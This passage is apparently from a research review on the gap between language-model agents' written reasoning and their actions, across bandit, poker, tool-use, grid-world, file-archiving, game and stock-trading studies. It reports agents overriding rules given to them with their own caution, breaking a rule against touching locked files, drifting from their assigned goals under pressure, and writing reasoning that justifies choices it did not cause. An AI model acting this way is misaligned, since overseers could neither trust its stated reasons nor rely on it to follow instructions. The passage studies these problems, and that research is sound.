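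Better average results can also hide short-sighted behaviour. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on bandits with five options. They used the standard definition of the greedy action, the option with the highest average reward so far. The table shows some of their results for 64 runs of 300 turns.

| Agent | Average payoff | Chose the option with the highest average so far | Never chose the best option after turn 150 |
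|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded for copying UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |

UCB itself made the greedy choice on 95 percent of turns, because after enough exploration the option that looks best usually is the best. A high rate of greedy choices is therefore weak evidence of short-sightedness. UCB and the greedy rule differ mostly on early turns, such as the tenth choice in the two-option example.

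The always-greedy agent earned almost as much as UCB on average, but in a quarter of its runs it abandoned the best option for good. An agent like this does very well in some runs and badly in others, depending on its luck in the first few turns. Short-sighted decisions can therefore make results vary widely between runs even when the agent always follows the same simple rule. Training made the model behave more like this, so that in a given run it tended to choose the best option either nearly always or hardly ever. But the difference between 9.4 and 4.7 percent is only six runs against three, which is too small to show that the trained model was worse than UCB in this respect.

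The trained model's reasoning helps to explain its behaviour. In 98 percent of its rationales, it used a version of the UCB formula that replaces the total number of choices with the number of times it has chosen the option being scored. With the constant that Chen and colleagues used, the bonus for an option tried twice stays at 0.37 under this formula, however long the agent neglects it. Under UCB itself, the bonus would grow from 0.54 after ten total choices to 0.84 after 300, and the agent would eventually try the option again.

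The model's choices matched its own formula better than they matched real UCB, although it often made arithmetic errors and usually took the greedy action when it departed from the formula. So its rationale described its policy fairly faithfully, but the policy was short-sighted. Someone who saw only that the rationale included an exploration term might have thought the policy was far-sighted.

### Poker hands with a calculable answer

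Wang's poker experiment can locate a failure more precisely because it records the model's inputs, its rule and its announced decision on separate lines. A program estimates the hand's equity from 500 simulated deals. The pot odds are the amount the player must add to stay in, divided by the pot after adding it. Under the reference rule, the player folds if equity is below the pot odds, calls if the two are within 0.05 of each other, and raises if equity is higher than that.

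In the hand from the first section, Claude Haiku 4.5 announced a call with equity of 0.42 and a price of 0.167. Its own rule required a raise, since the equity was almost twice the 0.217 needed for one. A price of 0.167 could mean adding 10 chips to a pot of 50. Ignoring later bets, the player would win 60 chips 42 percent of the time, or 25.2 on average, for the 10 added, so folding would clearly be wrong.

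Haiku also submitted a call. The announced and submitted moves disagreed in only 0.7 to 1.8 percent of decisions, depending on the model. The misleading rates of 22 to 26 percent came from a program that searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one it found. It would pick the wrong move from a sentence like "raising is stronger, though I could call." It also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Gemini's, so those rates don't cover all the decisions.

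Most of the failures came earlier. Over 150 hands, Haiku's moves matched the reference in 62 percent of decisions. Wang sorted the errors with complete records (653 for Haiku and 466 for DeepSeek-Reasoner) into three groups.

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicts the model's own rule and numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
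| Borderline hand, close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Only the middle row shows a knowing-doing gap, which covers about 11 percent of all Haiku's decisions and 3 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. This measure doesn't depend on the reference rule being good poker strategy, because it compares the model's decision with the rule and numbers the model itself wrote down.

In 217 of the 218 cases where Haiku misapplied the rule, the rule required a raise and the model chose something more cautious. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, and that phrases such as "marginal strength" show caution overriding the calculation.

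The asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems. Raising is the most aggressive move available, so when the rule requires a raise, any mistake must be a more cautious move. The rule also requires a raise very often. If a player can stay in for free, the price is zero, and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. Few good players would do that, so some of Haiku's misapplications may have been sensible poker. A fairer test would compare how often the model breaks the rule when the rule requires a fold with how often it does when the rule requires a raise.

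Wang's second experiment is more convincing, because it changed the instructions. Half the players received an extra instruction to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats about the hand, and raise when the numbers required it, "even with a weak-looking hand". Misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6 to 68.8 percent. Haiku could evidently follow the rule in many cases where it otherwise would not have. It may have treated the original rule as advice it could override with its own judgement. The new instruction both banned caveats and required raising, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

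Giving a model the rule was not enough by itself. In another comparison, Wang gave some players the rule but had them reply with only a move. Haiku then agreed with the reference in 54.6 percent of decisions, compared with 53.1 percent when it had neither the rule nor written reasoning, and 61.0 percent when Wang asked for step-by-step reasoning without supplying the rule. Gemini did worst when it had the rule but could reply with only a move.

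### Where the two studies place the gap

Schmied and colleagues describe a model that works out the right action but fails to take it, while Wang finds that models' actions almost always match their stated conclusions. These findings seem to disagree mostly because the studies measure different things. Schmied and colleagues compare the calculated scores with the final action, which combines the step from reasoning to stated conclusion with the step from conclusion to action. Wang measures the two steps separately and finds nearly all the failures in the first.

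Gemma's printed response fits Wang's account, because the text identifies green as the best button before the model presses it. One response can't show that the rest were similar, but researchers could easily check by having the model write the best button on a separate line, then comparing that line with both the scores above it and the button pressed.

The rates can't be compared directly. Gemma failed to act on a correct rationale in roughly two-thirds of all its decisions, against 11 percent for Haiku. But Gemma 2 is an older model, and a single untried button could count against it on turn after turn. In Wang's poker study, every player started every hand with 10,000 chips, so no decision affected the next hand. This also makes the poker study less relevant to long-term goals.

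Smaller models may also fail to act on their own reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes a hand in which Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a ten and a three were weak and that folding was best, then raised. The study scored consistency between reasoning and action from 0 to 2, and the averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Each model had only 20 samples, so an average of 1.85 is just three points short of the maximum total of 40. The smaller models scored much lower on factual accuracy, with Qwen2.5-3B at 0.18 in one of the two games. Bad reasoning was therefore a bigger problem for the weakest players than failing to follow good reasoning.

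### Knowing when to use a tool

Reasoning sometimes narrows the gap. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, the agents moved more consistently with their beliefs about the map after reasoning. Results from a tool-use benchmark suggest that the benefit depends on what the right action is.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required external tools, such as a live weather service, while others, such as translating a sentence, required none. A third group combined the two, as in a request for the capital of France and today's weather there. The researchers tested what each model knew by asking which tools a task needed, without letting it carry out the task. They tested how it acted by letting it work freely and recording which tools it used.

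One measure of whether a model is worse at judging or at acting is the share of tasks on which it judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share on which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that required tools, this difference was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for its reasoning version.

A difference of zero can be misleading, however. GPT-4o scored exactly zero on the mixed tasks because the two kinds of mismatch were equally common, but it got both the judgement and the action wrong on 89 percent of those tasks. A clearer measure is how often a model used the wrong tools after judging the task correctly. The table gives this share, calculated from Li and colleagues' results, for three models they tested both with and without extended reasoning.

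| Model | Tools required: standard | Tools required: reasoning | No tools needed: standard | No tools needed: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 4% | 22% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 6% | 79% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 7% | 69% | 69% |

The reasoning versions were better at acting on what they knew when a task required tools, but reasoning didn't help when the right action was to use none, and two of the three models did worse with it. The 22 percent for standard Qwen3-235B comes from only about 32 tasks, because the model rarely recognised that it needed no tools. But across all 398 tasks that needed no tools, the standard version used none in 45 percent, compared with 19 percent for the reasoning version.

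In the mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the right tools about 71 percent of the time, far more often than most models, but it then used a different set in four-fifths of the cases where it had identified the right ones. A model that identifies the right tools more often has more chances to fail to use them, so the gap between reasoning and action can widen as reasoning improves, if action improves more slowly.

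Using an unnecessary tool is not always a mistake, either. On tasks that needed no tools, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always used some, and a model judge passed 96 percent of its attempts. GPT-5 used none in 59 percent of these tasks, and the judge passed 61 percent of its attempts. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra tools helped. But an agent that says it could translate a sentence unaided and then checks a dictionary isn't being irrational, although the check takes time and costs the user money.

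Unlike the bandit and poker studies, the benchmark also collected the judgement and the action in separate sessions, so the model couldn't see its earlier judgement when it acted. Gemma, by contrast, pressed green directly below its own calculation that the untried buttons scored higher. The benchmark therefore measures a looser inconsistency, closer to that of a person who gives one answer in a survey and behaves differently the next day.

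### Why choosing step by step can fail

An agent can also follow its reasoning exactly and still make short-sighted decisions if it reasons only about the next step. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that such an agent can do arbitrarily worse than one that plans. They model the short-sighted agent as a rule that scores each available action by how good it looks now and always takes the one with the highest score.

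The proof needs only a small decision tree. Suppose the agent has two choices at the start and gives A the higher score.

```
Start
 ├── A (looks good: score 0.8) ──> next step pays 0
 └── B (looks poor: score 0.3) ──> next step pays 100
```

Neither action gives an immediate reward. The agent takes A, because it scores 0.8 and B scores 0.3, and ends with 0. An agent that looked one step further would take B and receive 100. That reward could be made arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much the step-by-step agent can lose. The same construction works for any scoring rule that ever scores one action above another, because the task designer can put the reward behind the lower-scoring action.

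Beam search, which keeps several of the best-scoring paths open instead of one, doesn't solve the problem. If it keeps three, the designer can add four worthless options that all score higher than B, and the search drops B at the first step, before reaching the reward.

Looking ahead lets an agent plan for later rewards, but only for those it can see. Wang and colleagues construct a task of H moves for an agent that can see the rewards of its next k moves. Every important reward comes one move too late for the agent to see, so it misses (H − 1) / (k + 1) of them, rounded down. In a task of 13 moves, an agent that sees two moves ahead misses four rewards, and one that sees five moves ahead still misses two.

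The proof covers the worst case, in a task built to defeat a particular scoring rule, so it doesn't show that step-by-step choice usually fails. Choosing one step at a time is short-sighted only when the score leaves out later consequences. UCB also scores every option and takes the highest without simulating future turns, but it works well in bandits because its bonus reflects what the agent could gain later from exploring now.

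The proof also doesn't show that language models reason in this way. Wang and colleagues assume that written reasoning amounts to following a local score, but a model can look ahead in its text. Given the tree above, it could write that A leads to 0 and B leads to 100, and then choose B. Their results suggest that this ability matters. On ALFWorld's household tasks, an ordinary ReAct agent succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Their planner, FLARE, which simulates several moves ahead and replans after each one, reached 77.8 percent. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 percent without a separate planner.

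The experiments show that the first step can decide the outcome. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts that included traps, first steps that scored well but led nowhere useful. The step-by-step agent took the trap 55.6 percent of the time, and FLARE took it 17.8 percent of the time. Some of this difference comes from the design, since the traps were chosen for their high scores. Better evidence comes from tests in which the researchers forced the first step. All the methods did equally well after the correct step, and all of them failed after the trap. Without forcing, the step-by-step agent recovered from its first error only 5.4 percent of the time.

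An agent might therefore sincerely write that it wants the highest total and still choose A. Its reasoning trace can help show why. If the agent writes in the trace that A leads to 0 and B to 100, but chooses A anyway, that is a knowing-doing gap. If it never works out in the trace where either branch leads, it did not use the long-term goal to compare them, and following its reasoning more closely would not change the choice.

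## Experiments that edit the reasoning or read the model's internal state

A reasoning trace can show that a model never worked out where an action would lead. When a model does reason about this in its trace, reading the trace can't establish whether that reasoning affected the choice, because something in the prompt may have produced both.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing only the written reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a simple case in which a model reasons from an image that it should turn left. The researchers change "left" to "right" in the reasoning and keep the image, instructions and model the same. If the decision also changes, the edit must have caused it.

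### How the techniques work

Researchers edit a model's reasoning by deleting part of it, inserting a sentence, or replacing all of it with reasoning the model wrote in a different situation. They can also force an early answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes stopping the reasoning after each step, adding a marker that ends it, and recording the answer the model then gives. This produces a series of provisional answers, from one with no reasoning to one with all of it. Each answer shows what the model would have done if it had stopped reasoning at that point, but not necessarily that it had already decided.

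Other techniques examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the agent is carrying a key. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations and see whether the agent's action changes.

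Researchers can also infer what an agent values from its choices. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed actions and looks for rewards that would explain them (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An agent that repeatedly walks past a coin to reach a key presumably values the key more. The inference can be wrong because the classic methods assume that the agent behaves optimally (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). For example, an agent that wants the coin but misreads the map would seem not to want it.

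### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues combined these techniques in a study of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. On a 9-by-9 grid, the model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. It could see the whole map, and a program could calculate the shortest route.

A bad move in this world has three possible explanations. The agent may have misjudged its situation, valued the wrong thing, or failed to act on beliefs and values that were sound. To measure the last of these, Okcu and colleagues estimated two quantities. The belief q(s) is the probability, according to their probes, that the agent is in state s, meaning a certain location with or without the key and with the door open or closed. The value g(s) is how much the agent seems to want to be in that state, inferred from its moves. If T(s, a)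 is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, the expected value of an action is

V(a) = Σ q(s) × g(T(s, a)), summed over all states s

and the belief-action gap of the chosen action is

R = (the highest V of any available action) − V(chosen action)

The gap is therefore the difference in value between the best action and the one the agent took, both judged by the agent's estimated beliefs and values. A gap of zero means the action is consistent with those beliefs and values, even if they are wrong.

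In this invented example, an agent is probably at X but may be at Y.

| Action | Value if at X (70%) | Value if at Y (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |

If the agent moves right, its belief-action gap is 3.8 − 2.6 = 1.2. It loses another 4.7 − 3.8 = 0.9 because it is uncertain about its location. An agent that knew its location would go up at X and right at Y, for an average of 4.7.

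The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded belief also became less certain. Its entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is, rose from 1.49 to 2.09, and the probe's accuracy in identifying the exact location fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent. Reasoning seems to have made the moves more consistent with the agent's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

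The size of the drop is hard to interpret because Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. The values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29.2 percent of moves in new states, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. The values fitted afterwards predicted 45.2 percent. A poor model of an agent's values can make consistent moves look inconsistent. However, the drop persisted when the researchers changed how strongly they assumed the fitted values govern the moves.

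A separate test on a four-room map suggests that the agent did not use some of the useful information in its activations. A model fitted to the same activations could predict the shortest-route move 96.0 percent of the time, but the agent's actual move only 45.4 percent of the time. Part of the first figure may come from the fitted model computing the route from the agent's position.

In an earlier grid-world study of the same language model, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to predict the agent's next ten moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent of the time after it. Activations from before reasoning gave better predictions of the next five moves in exact order, but these were right only 7.3 percent of the time. Reasoning may therefore shift the information in the activations from the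 longer route towards the immediate step. But the agent reasoned again before each later move, so a probe that predicts those moves has not necessarily detected a plan.

### Swapping the reasoning

Editing the written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice of move in the same world. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

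Borrowing only the first tenth of the reasoning had nearly as strong an effect. Early reasoning in this task mostly restates the map, so the borrowed text may have redirected the agent by giving it false information about its position, before any argument for a move appeared.

Okcu and colleagues could also redirect the model by adding a single sentence stating that its second choice was the correct move, then forcing it to answer. The model always switched to that move when the probability of its eventual choice was below 0.7, and still switched 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 percent of the time.

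In this test, the model can easily copy the move named in the inserted sentence, because the sentence comes just before the model answers and the model has no chance to detect the mistake. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models reading a finished chain of reasoning tend to follow the answer written in it instead of retracing the steps. The steps did matter while the models were writing them. Fewer than 5 percent of the final answers that were correct had already been correct after the first step.

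Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, designed a more controlled swap. Their agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching any locked ones. Occasionally, a message told the agent that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 1.9 percent when it reasoned first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2 and 4.8 percent.

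Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the model's reasoning between two copies of the same history that differed only in whether one file was locked. The models never moved the locked file when they kept the reasoning they had written for the locked copy. When that reasoning was replaced with what they had written for the unlocked copy, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

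The agent often does something else on a given turn even when the file is available, which may make those counts look modest. When the file really was unlocked, the same reasoning led the models to move it in 45 and 41 pairs, so with the reasoning held constant, the actual state of the file made almost no difference.

The result was less general when a lock had switched during the history. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the swap. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 without the swap. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file in these cases even when its own reasoning was about an unlocked file, so there was little behaviour for the swap to change.

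When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about the lock and left the rest of the reasoning alone, the move changed in just one pair. The action seems to depend more on the conclusion of the reasoning than on the fact it cites. If an agent writes "twenty turns remain, so I should invest", replacing the whole passage could change its decision even if changing "twenty" to "one" would not, because "I should invest" would still be there. Changing the action by swapping the whole passage therefore shows that the text affects the action, but not that the cited reason does. A better test of the reason would change "twenty" and have the model write the rest again.

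The file task also separates the effects of fresh reasoning and old notes. Over eight turns, deleting the reasoning from earlier turns barely affected Qwen3-8B, as long as it reasoned again at each turn. Over sixteen turns, deletion raised its rate of violations from 1.7 to 4.6 percent. When a note correctly described a file as unlocked but the file was then locked, Qwen3-8B still moved it in 31 of 75 cases without fresh reasoning and in 21 of 75 with it. An agent that sticks to its stated plan after circumstances change can look committed to a long-term goal, but it may be following an outdated note.

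Training can make a model less likely to follow bad reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted plausible but wrong rationales into 400 choices between two actions in ALFWorld's household tasks. The original model took the action the rationale favoured 81.75 percent of the time, and a version trained to evaluate actions did so 28.25 percent of the time.

### Lookahead that barely affects the move

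The most direct evidence on long-term reasoning comes from a board game. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, where a piece can go in any empty cell. They then used GPT-5 to turn each reasoning trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered, the opponent's possible replies, the model's answers to those, and so on.

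Chen and colleagues then compared two rules for predicting a model's move. A far-sighted rule scored the last positions in the tree and worked backwards, assuming each player would choose well. A short-sighted rule scored only the board immediately after each candidate move. The short-sighted rule made better predictions for every model they analysed. When the rules disagreed, only the short-sighted rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the far-sighted rule was right on 512.

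They also deleted paragraphs from the reasoning traces of three models and had each model choose again. In every case they removed the paragraphs containing the final decision, so that the model couldn't copy its earlier answer.

| What else they removed | Moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| All analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| All analysis of the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
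| Analysis of the chosen move, except its immediate effects | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The analysis of the chosen move clearly influenced the decision, mostly through the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effects. Restoring the deeper lookahead reduced the share of changed moves by no more than 2.1 percentage points. These models wrote about later consequences, but their choices barely depended on what they wrote, a pattern that makes people doubt an agent's stated long-term reasons.

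However, the lookahead may have influenced the decision before it was deleted. A model may look several moves ahead, conclude that a move "looks strong", and then repeat that verdict in a paragraph that isn't deleted. Removing the lookahead would then change nothing, even though it shaped the verdict. Deleting it would also have no effect where it merely confirmed the model's first impression, so positions where the two differ would make a better test.

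The models' lookahead was shallow to begin with. Its average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, counting both players' moves. Chen and colleagues add that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model's predictions of them are unreliable. Even then, the written lookahead would be a poor guide to how the model chose its move.

### Beliefs about an opponent

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best long-term move depends on the opponent, so a player has to judge what kind of opponent it faces. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. The researchers told the model there was a 70 percent chance of another round, showed it up to ten past rounds, and asked which action "best serves your long-run interest". After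 every sentence of reasoning, they made it answer what kind of opponent it faced and whether to cooperate or defect.

Against all five strategies, changes in the answer about the opponent predicted later changes in the answer about the move better than the reverse. We would expect this order if beliefs shape actions. It could also arise because the model usually writes about the opponent first and calculates payoffs afterwards, so the text changes the answer about the opponent first and the answer about the move second.

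Tirapongprasert and colleagues also deleted sentences. In one round, removing a remark about the opponent's steady cooperation noticeably changed the model's predictions for the later sentences in which it settled on a belief. These deletions measured how sentences depend on one another, so they are weaker evidence about the final move than the four-in-a-row deletions.

The table compares the model's forced answers before any reasoning and after all of it.

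| Opponent | Identified correctly: before | After | Probability of the best move: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning improved play against four opponents and made it much worse against tit-for-tat. A general shift towards defection would explain much of this. Defecting is the best reply to the first three strategies, and to grim trigger once the player has defected. Tit-for-tat is the only opponent in the table against which cooperation stays the best policy throughout, but the model's reasoning about its "long-run interest" usually led it to defect in those games.

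With a 70 percent chance of another round, cooperating throughout against tit-for-tat earns 10 points on average and defecting throughout earns about 7.3. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation lowers the average only slightly, to 9.9. The model defected more persistently than that, and its average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten.

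In 94.6 percent of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had the right answer at some earlier point in the trace. In one such round, the model was confident that it faced tit-for-tat until it reread an old defection in the history, argued itself out of the belief and moved towards defecting.

The 94.6 percent figure probably overstates how often reasoning overturned a well-founded belief. The model named tit-for-tat in about half of all rounds before it had reasoned, and its answer often fluctuated from sentence to sentence. The evidence could also be ambiguous, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects. Cooperating once would lose the model 1 point but show which opponent it faced, much like pressing an untried button in the bandit task.

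Tirapongprasert and colleagues also searched for considerations that the model never wrote down. They used the Jacobian lens, which uses the activations at an intermediate layer to estimate which words the model is inclined to produce later. In one round, "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. In about 74 percent of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the readout but never in the written reasoning. A word counted if it was among the top 20 candidates, and a long trace gives it many chances to rank that high. The researchers didn't test whether removing these concepts changed the model's moves, so fear of exploitation is only a possible unwritten reason for defecting.

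### When a decision settles

If a decision settles early, the reasons a model writes afterwards can't have produced it. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues forced answers at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 traces. The preferred move changed six times on average, then stopped changing at a median of 49 percent of the way through the trace. In the 753 traces where the announcement of the move could be identified, it came a median of 523 tokens after the preference settled. This gap may be somewhat inflated, because a sentence counted as the announcement only if no later sentence mentioned a different move.

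In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the choice between cooperating and defecting settled at a median of 98 percent of the way through the trace. Beliefs settled earlier, at 29 percent for an opponent that always defects and 88 percent for one that plays tit-for-tat.

The two studies define settling differently. Okcu and colleagues counted a decision as settled once the top-ranked move stopped changing, even if its probability was still rising. When they required the eventual move to stay above a probability of 0.8, the median settling point shifted from 49 to 65 percent. Tirapongprasert and colleagues counted a decision as settled once the probabilities stopped departing from their final values. By that standard, a late rise from 0.90 to 0.97 could delay the settling point even though the preferred move had long been the same.

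The tasks differ too. The grid-world agent sees the whole map at once and may favour a direction straight away. In the cases where the model eventually moved right, it gave that move a probability of 0.66 before it had done any reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model typically reviews the history, identifies the opponent and then compares payoffs, so it has less basis for a choice until late in the trace. The models are also different, and no one has yet run both models on both tasks with the same definition.

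A third possibility is that the measurement picks up words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on the activations of Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong option in its reasoning. The probes identified the option it was about to name 96.6 percent of the time, but the final answer only 22.1 percent of the time, close to the 18.6 percent expected by chance. The problem isn't universal, because with a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the option about to be named. It could still affect readings taken near the end of a trace, where the model is about to state its choice. In the grid world, this explanation is less likely because the preferred move became almost as clear in passages before any mention of a candidate move.

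Other results are mixed, and there is probably no general answer to when a language model decides. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that answers often settled in a single step well before the reasoning ended, and that stopping there could shorten the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for the model's decision did barely better than a prediction from the text alone until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but was almost perfect at the end.

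A settled preference can still be changed. The inserted sentence in the grid world overturned most preferences above 0.95, so "settled" means only that nothing in the rest of the trace changed the preference. Even so, reasons written after the preference settled are poor evidence of why the model chose as it did. A coder who labels a whole trace "long-term" because of its closing paragraphs may be relying on text that had no effect on the choice.

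### Information that a model has but may not use

In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well, from activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, how decisive the model was at that point, but editing those activations gave them little control over its moves. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, as often as a random push of the same size did. Replacing all the activations for those tokens at one layer with values from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8 percent of cases.

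These experiments may have failed because the researchers edited the wrong layer or direction, so they don't show that the activations are irrelevant. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with decisions about whether to call a software tool. They could sometimes read the decision from the activations before the model had written any reasoning, and pushing the activations in the corresponding direction changed the behaviour in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and test. When the behaviour changed, the written reasoning often justified the new choice instead of resisting it, even though the intervention had caused that choice.

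The file task shows more clearly that the model could have information and not act on it. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked, its answers were almost perfect for locks that had not switched since the history last stated them. Yet when the model acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were at files that had not switched since the history last described them as locked. In a test that placed an accurate table of all the locks right before the command, violations fell only from 49 to 32 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent when the model used its own reasoning. The model evidently needed to connect the fact to the rule about locked files, and writing the reasoning helped it do so.

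It is uncertain how far these results apply to agents with real long-term goals. In the grid world, the agent receives a fresh map at every step, and a wrong turn usually adds a few moves. The file task lasts eight or sixteen turns. An agent that has to keep a business solvent for a year faces slower consequences that are harder to trace to one decision.

The grid-world, file and prisoner's dilemma experiments also used small open models, with about 8 to 20 billion parameters, partly because reading or editing activations requires access to the model itself. Limited access affects even experiments that use only text. Chen and colleagues had to exclude 13 of the 27 entrants in their four-in-a-row tournament, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, from the reasoning analysis because outside researchers receive only summaries of those models' reasoning.

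## Holding to a stated goal in simulated stock trading

Simulated stock trading usually runs longer than the grid-world and file tasks, and a bad purchase stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. Researchers assign the agent's goal in the prompt, so they can measure what share of its money goes towards that goal.

### A fund manager with one goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made a language model the portfolio manager of a fictional hedge fund, Apex Capital. Each turn represents one quarter. The model receives a budget, news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it can look up companies' emissions and buy or sell shares. Its system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, sets one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in.

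The agent can't favor both high growth and low emissions. In one quarter, three of the companies on offer were heavy emitters with forecast growth of 8 to 11 percent, and the other three were clean-energy companies with forecast growth of less than 2 percent.

Arike and colleagues then pressured the agent to pursue the other goal, without ever telling it to change its goal. If its goal was low emissions, it read news about rival funds that had dropped their environmental rules and emails from a pension fund whose retirees were losing money. Staff distracted it with unrelated technical questions. Once it began to drift, it read articles praising the new direction.

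To measure drift through action, Arike and colleagues first ran the agent without pressure and recorded the share of its budget it invested in stocks that fit its goal. The drift score is that share minus the share under pressure, or zero if the result is negative. An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure scores 0.2.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared with a stronger prompt, in which the goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and the agent was instructed to ignore the other one. The scores with the simpler prompt may overstate the effect of the pressure. The runs without pressure all used the stronger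 prompt, so some of the difference could come from the wording.

### Buying the wrong stocks and failing to sell them

In a harder version of the task, the agent pursues one goal now for the sake of another later, which is closer to the long-term reasons in earlier sections. Its instructions were to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, a size that would allow "strategic environmental investments", and then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The first phase lasted 2 to 64 quarters and the second lasted 10. The agent had to check for itself whether the fund had reached the threshold.

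An agent can fail the second phase in two ways. It can keep buying high-emission stocks (drift through action), or it can buy low-emission stocks without selling the high-emission ones it already holds (drift through inaction). Arike and colleagues measure drift through inaction as the share of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks, minus the same share in a run without the first phase or any pressure.

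Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks in the second phase, but its inaction score rose as the first phase grew longer.

Part of that rise comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose the quarterly budget is constant, prices don't move, and an agent never sells but buys only the right stocks throughout a second phase of 10 quarters. After a first phase of 2 quarters, the old stocks make up 2/12 of its final portfolio, or 17 percent. After a first phase of 64 quarters, they make up 64/74, or 86 percent. The score is five times as high even though the agent behaves identically. A rising inaction score is therefore weak evidence that the agent holds to its goal less firmly over time.

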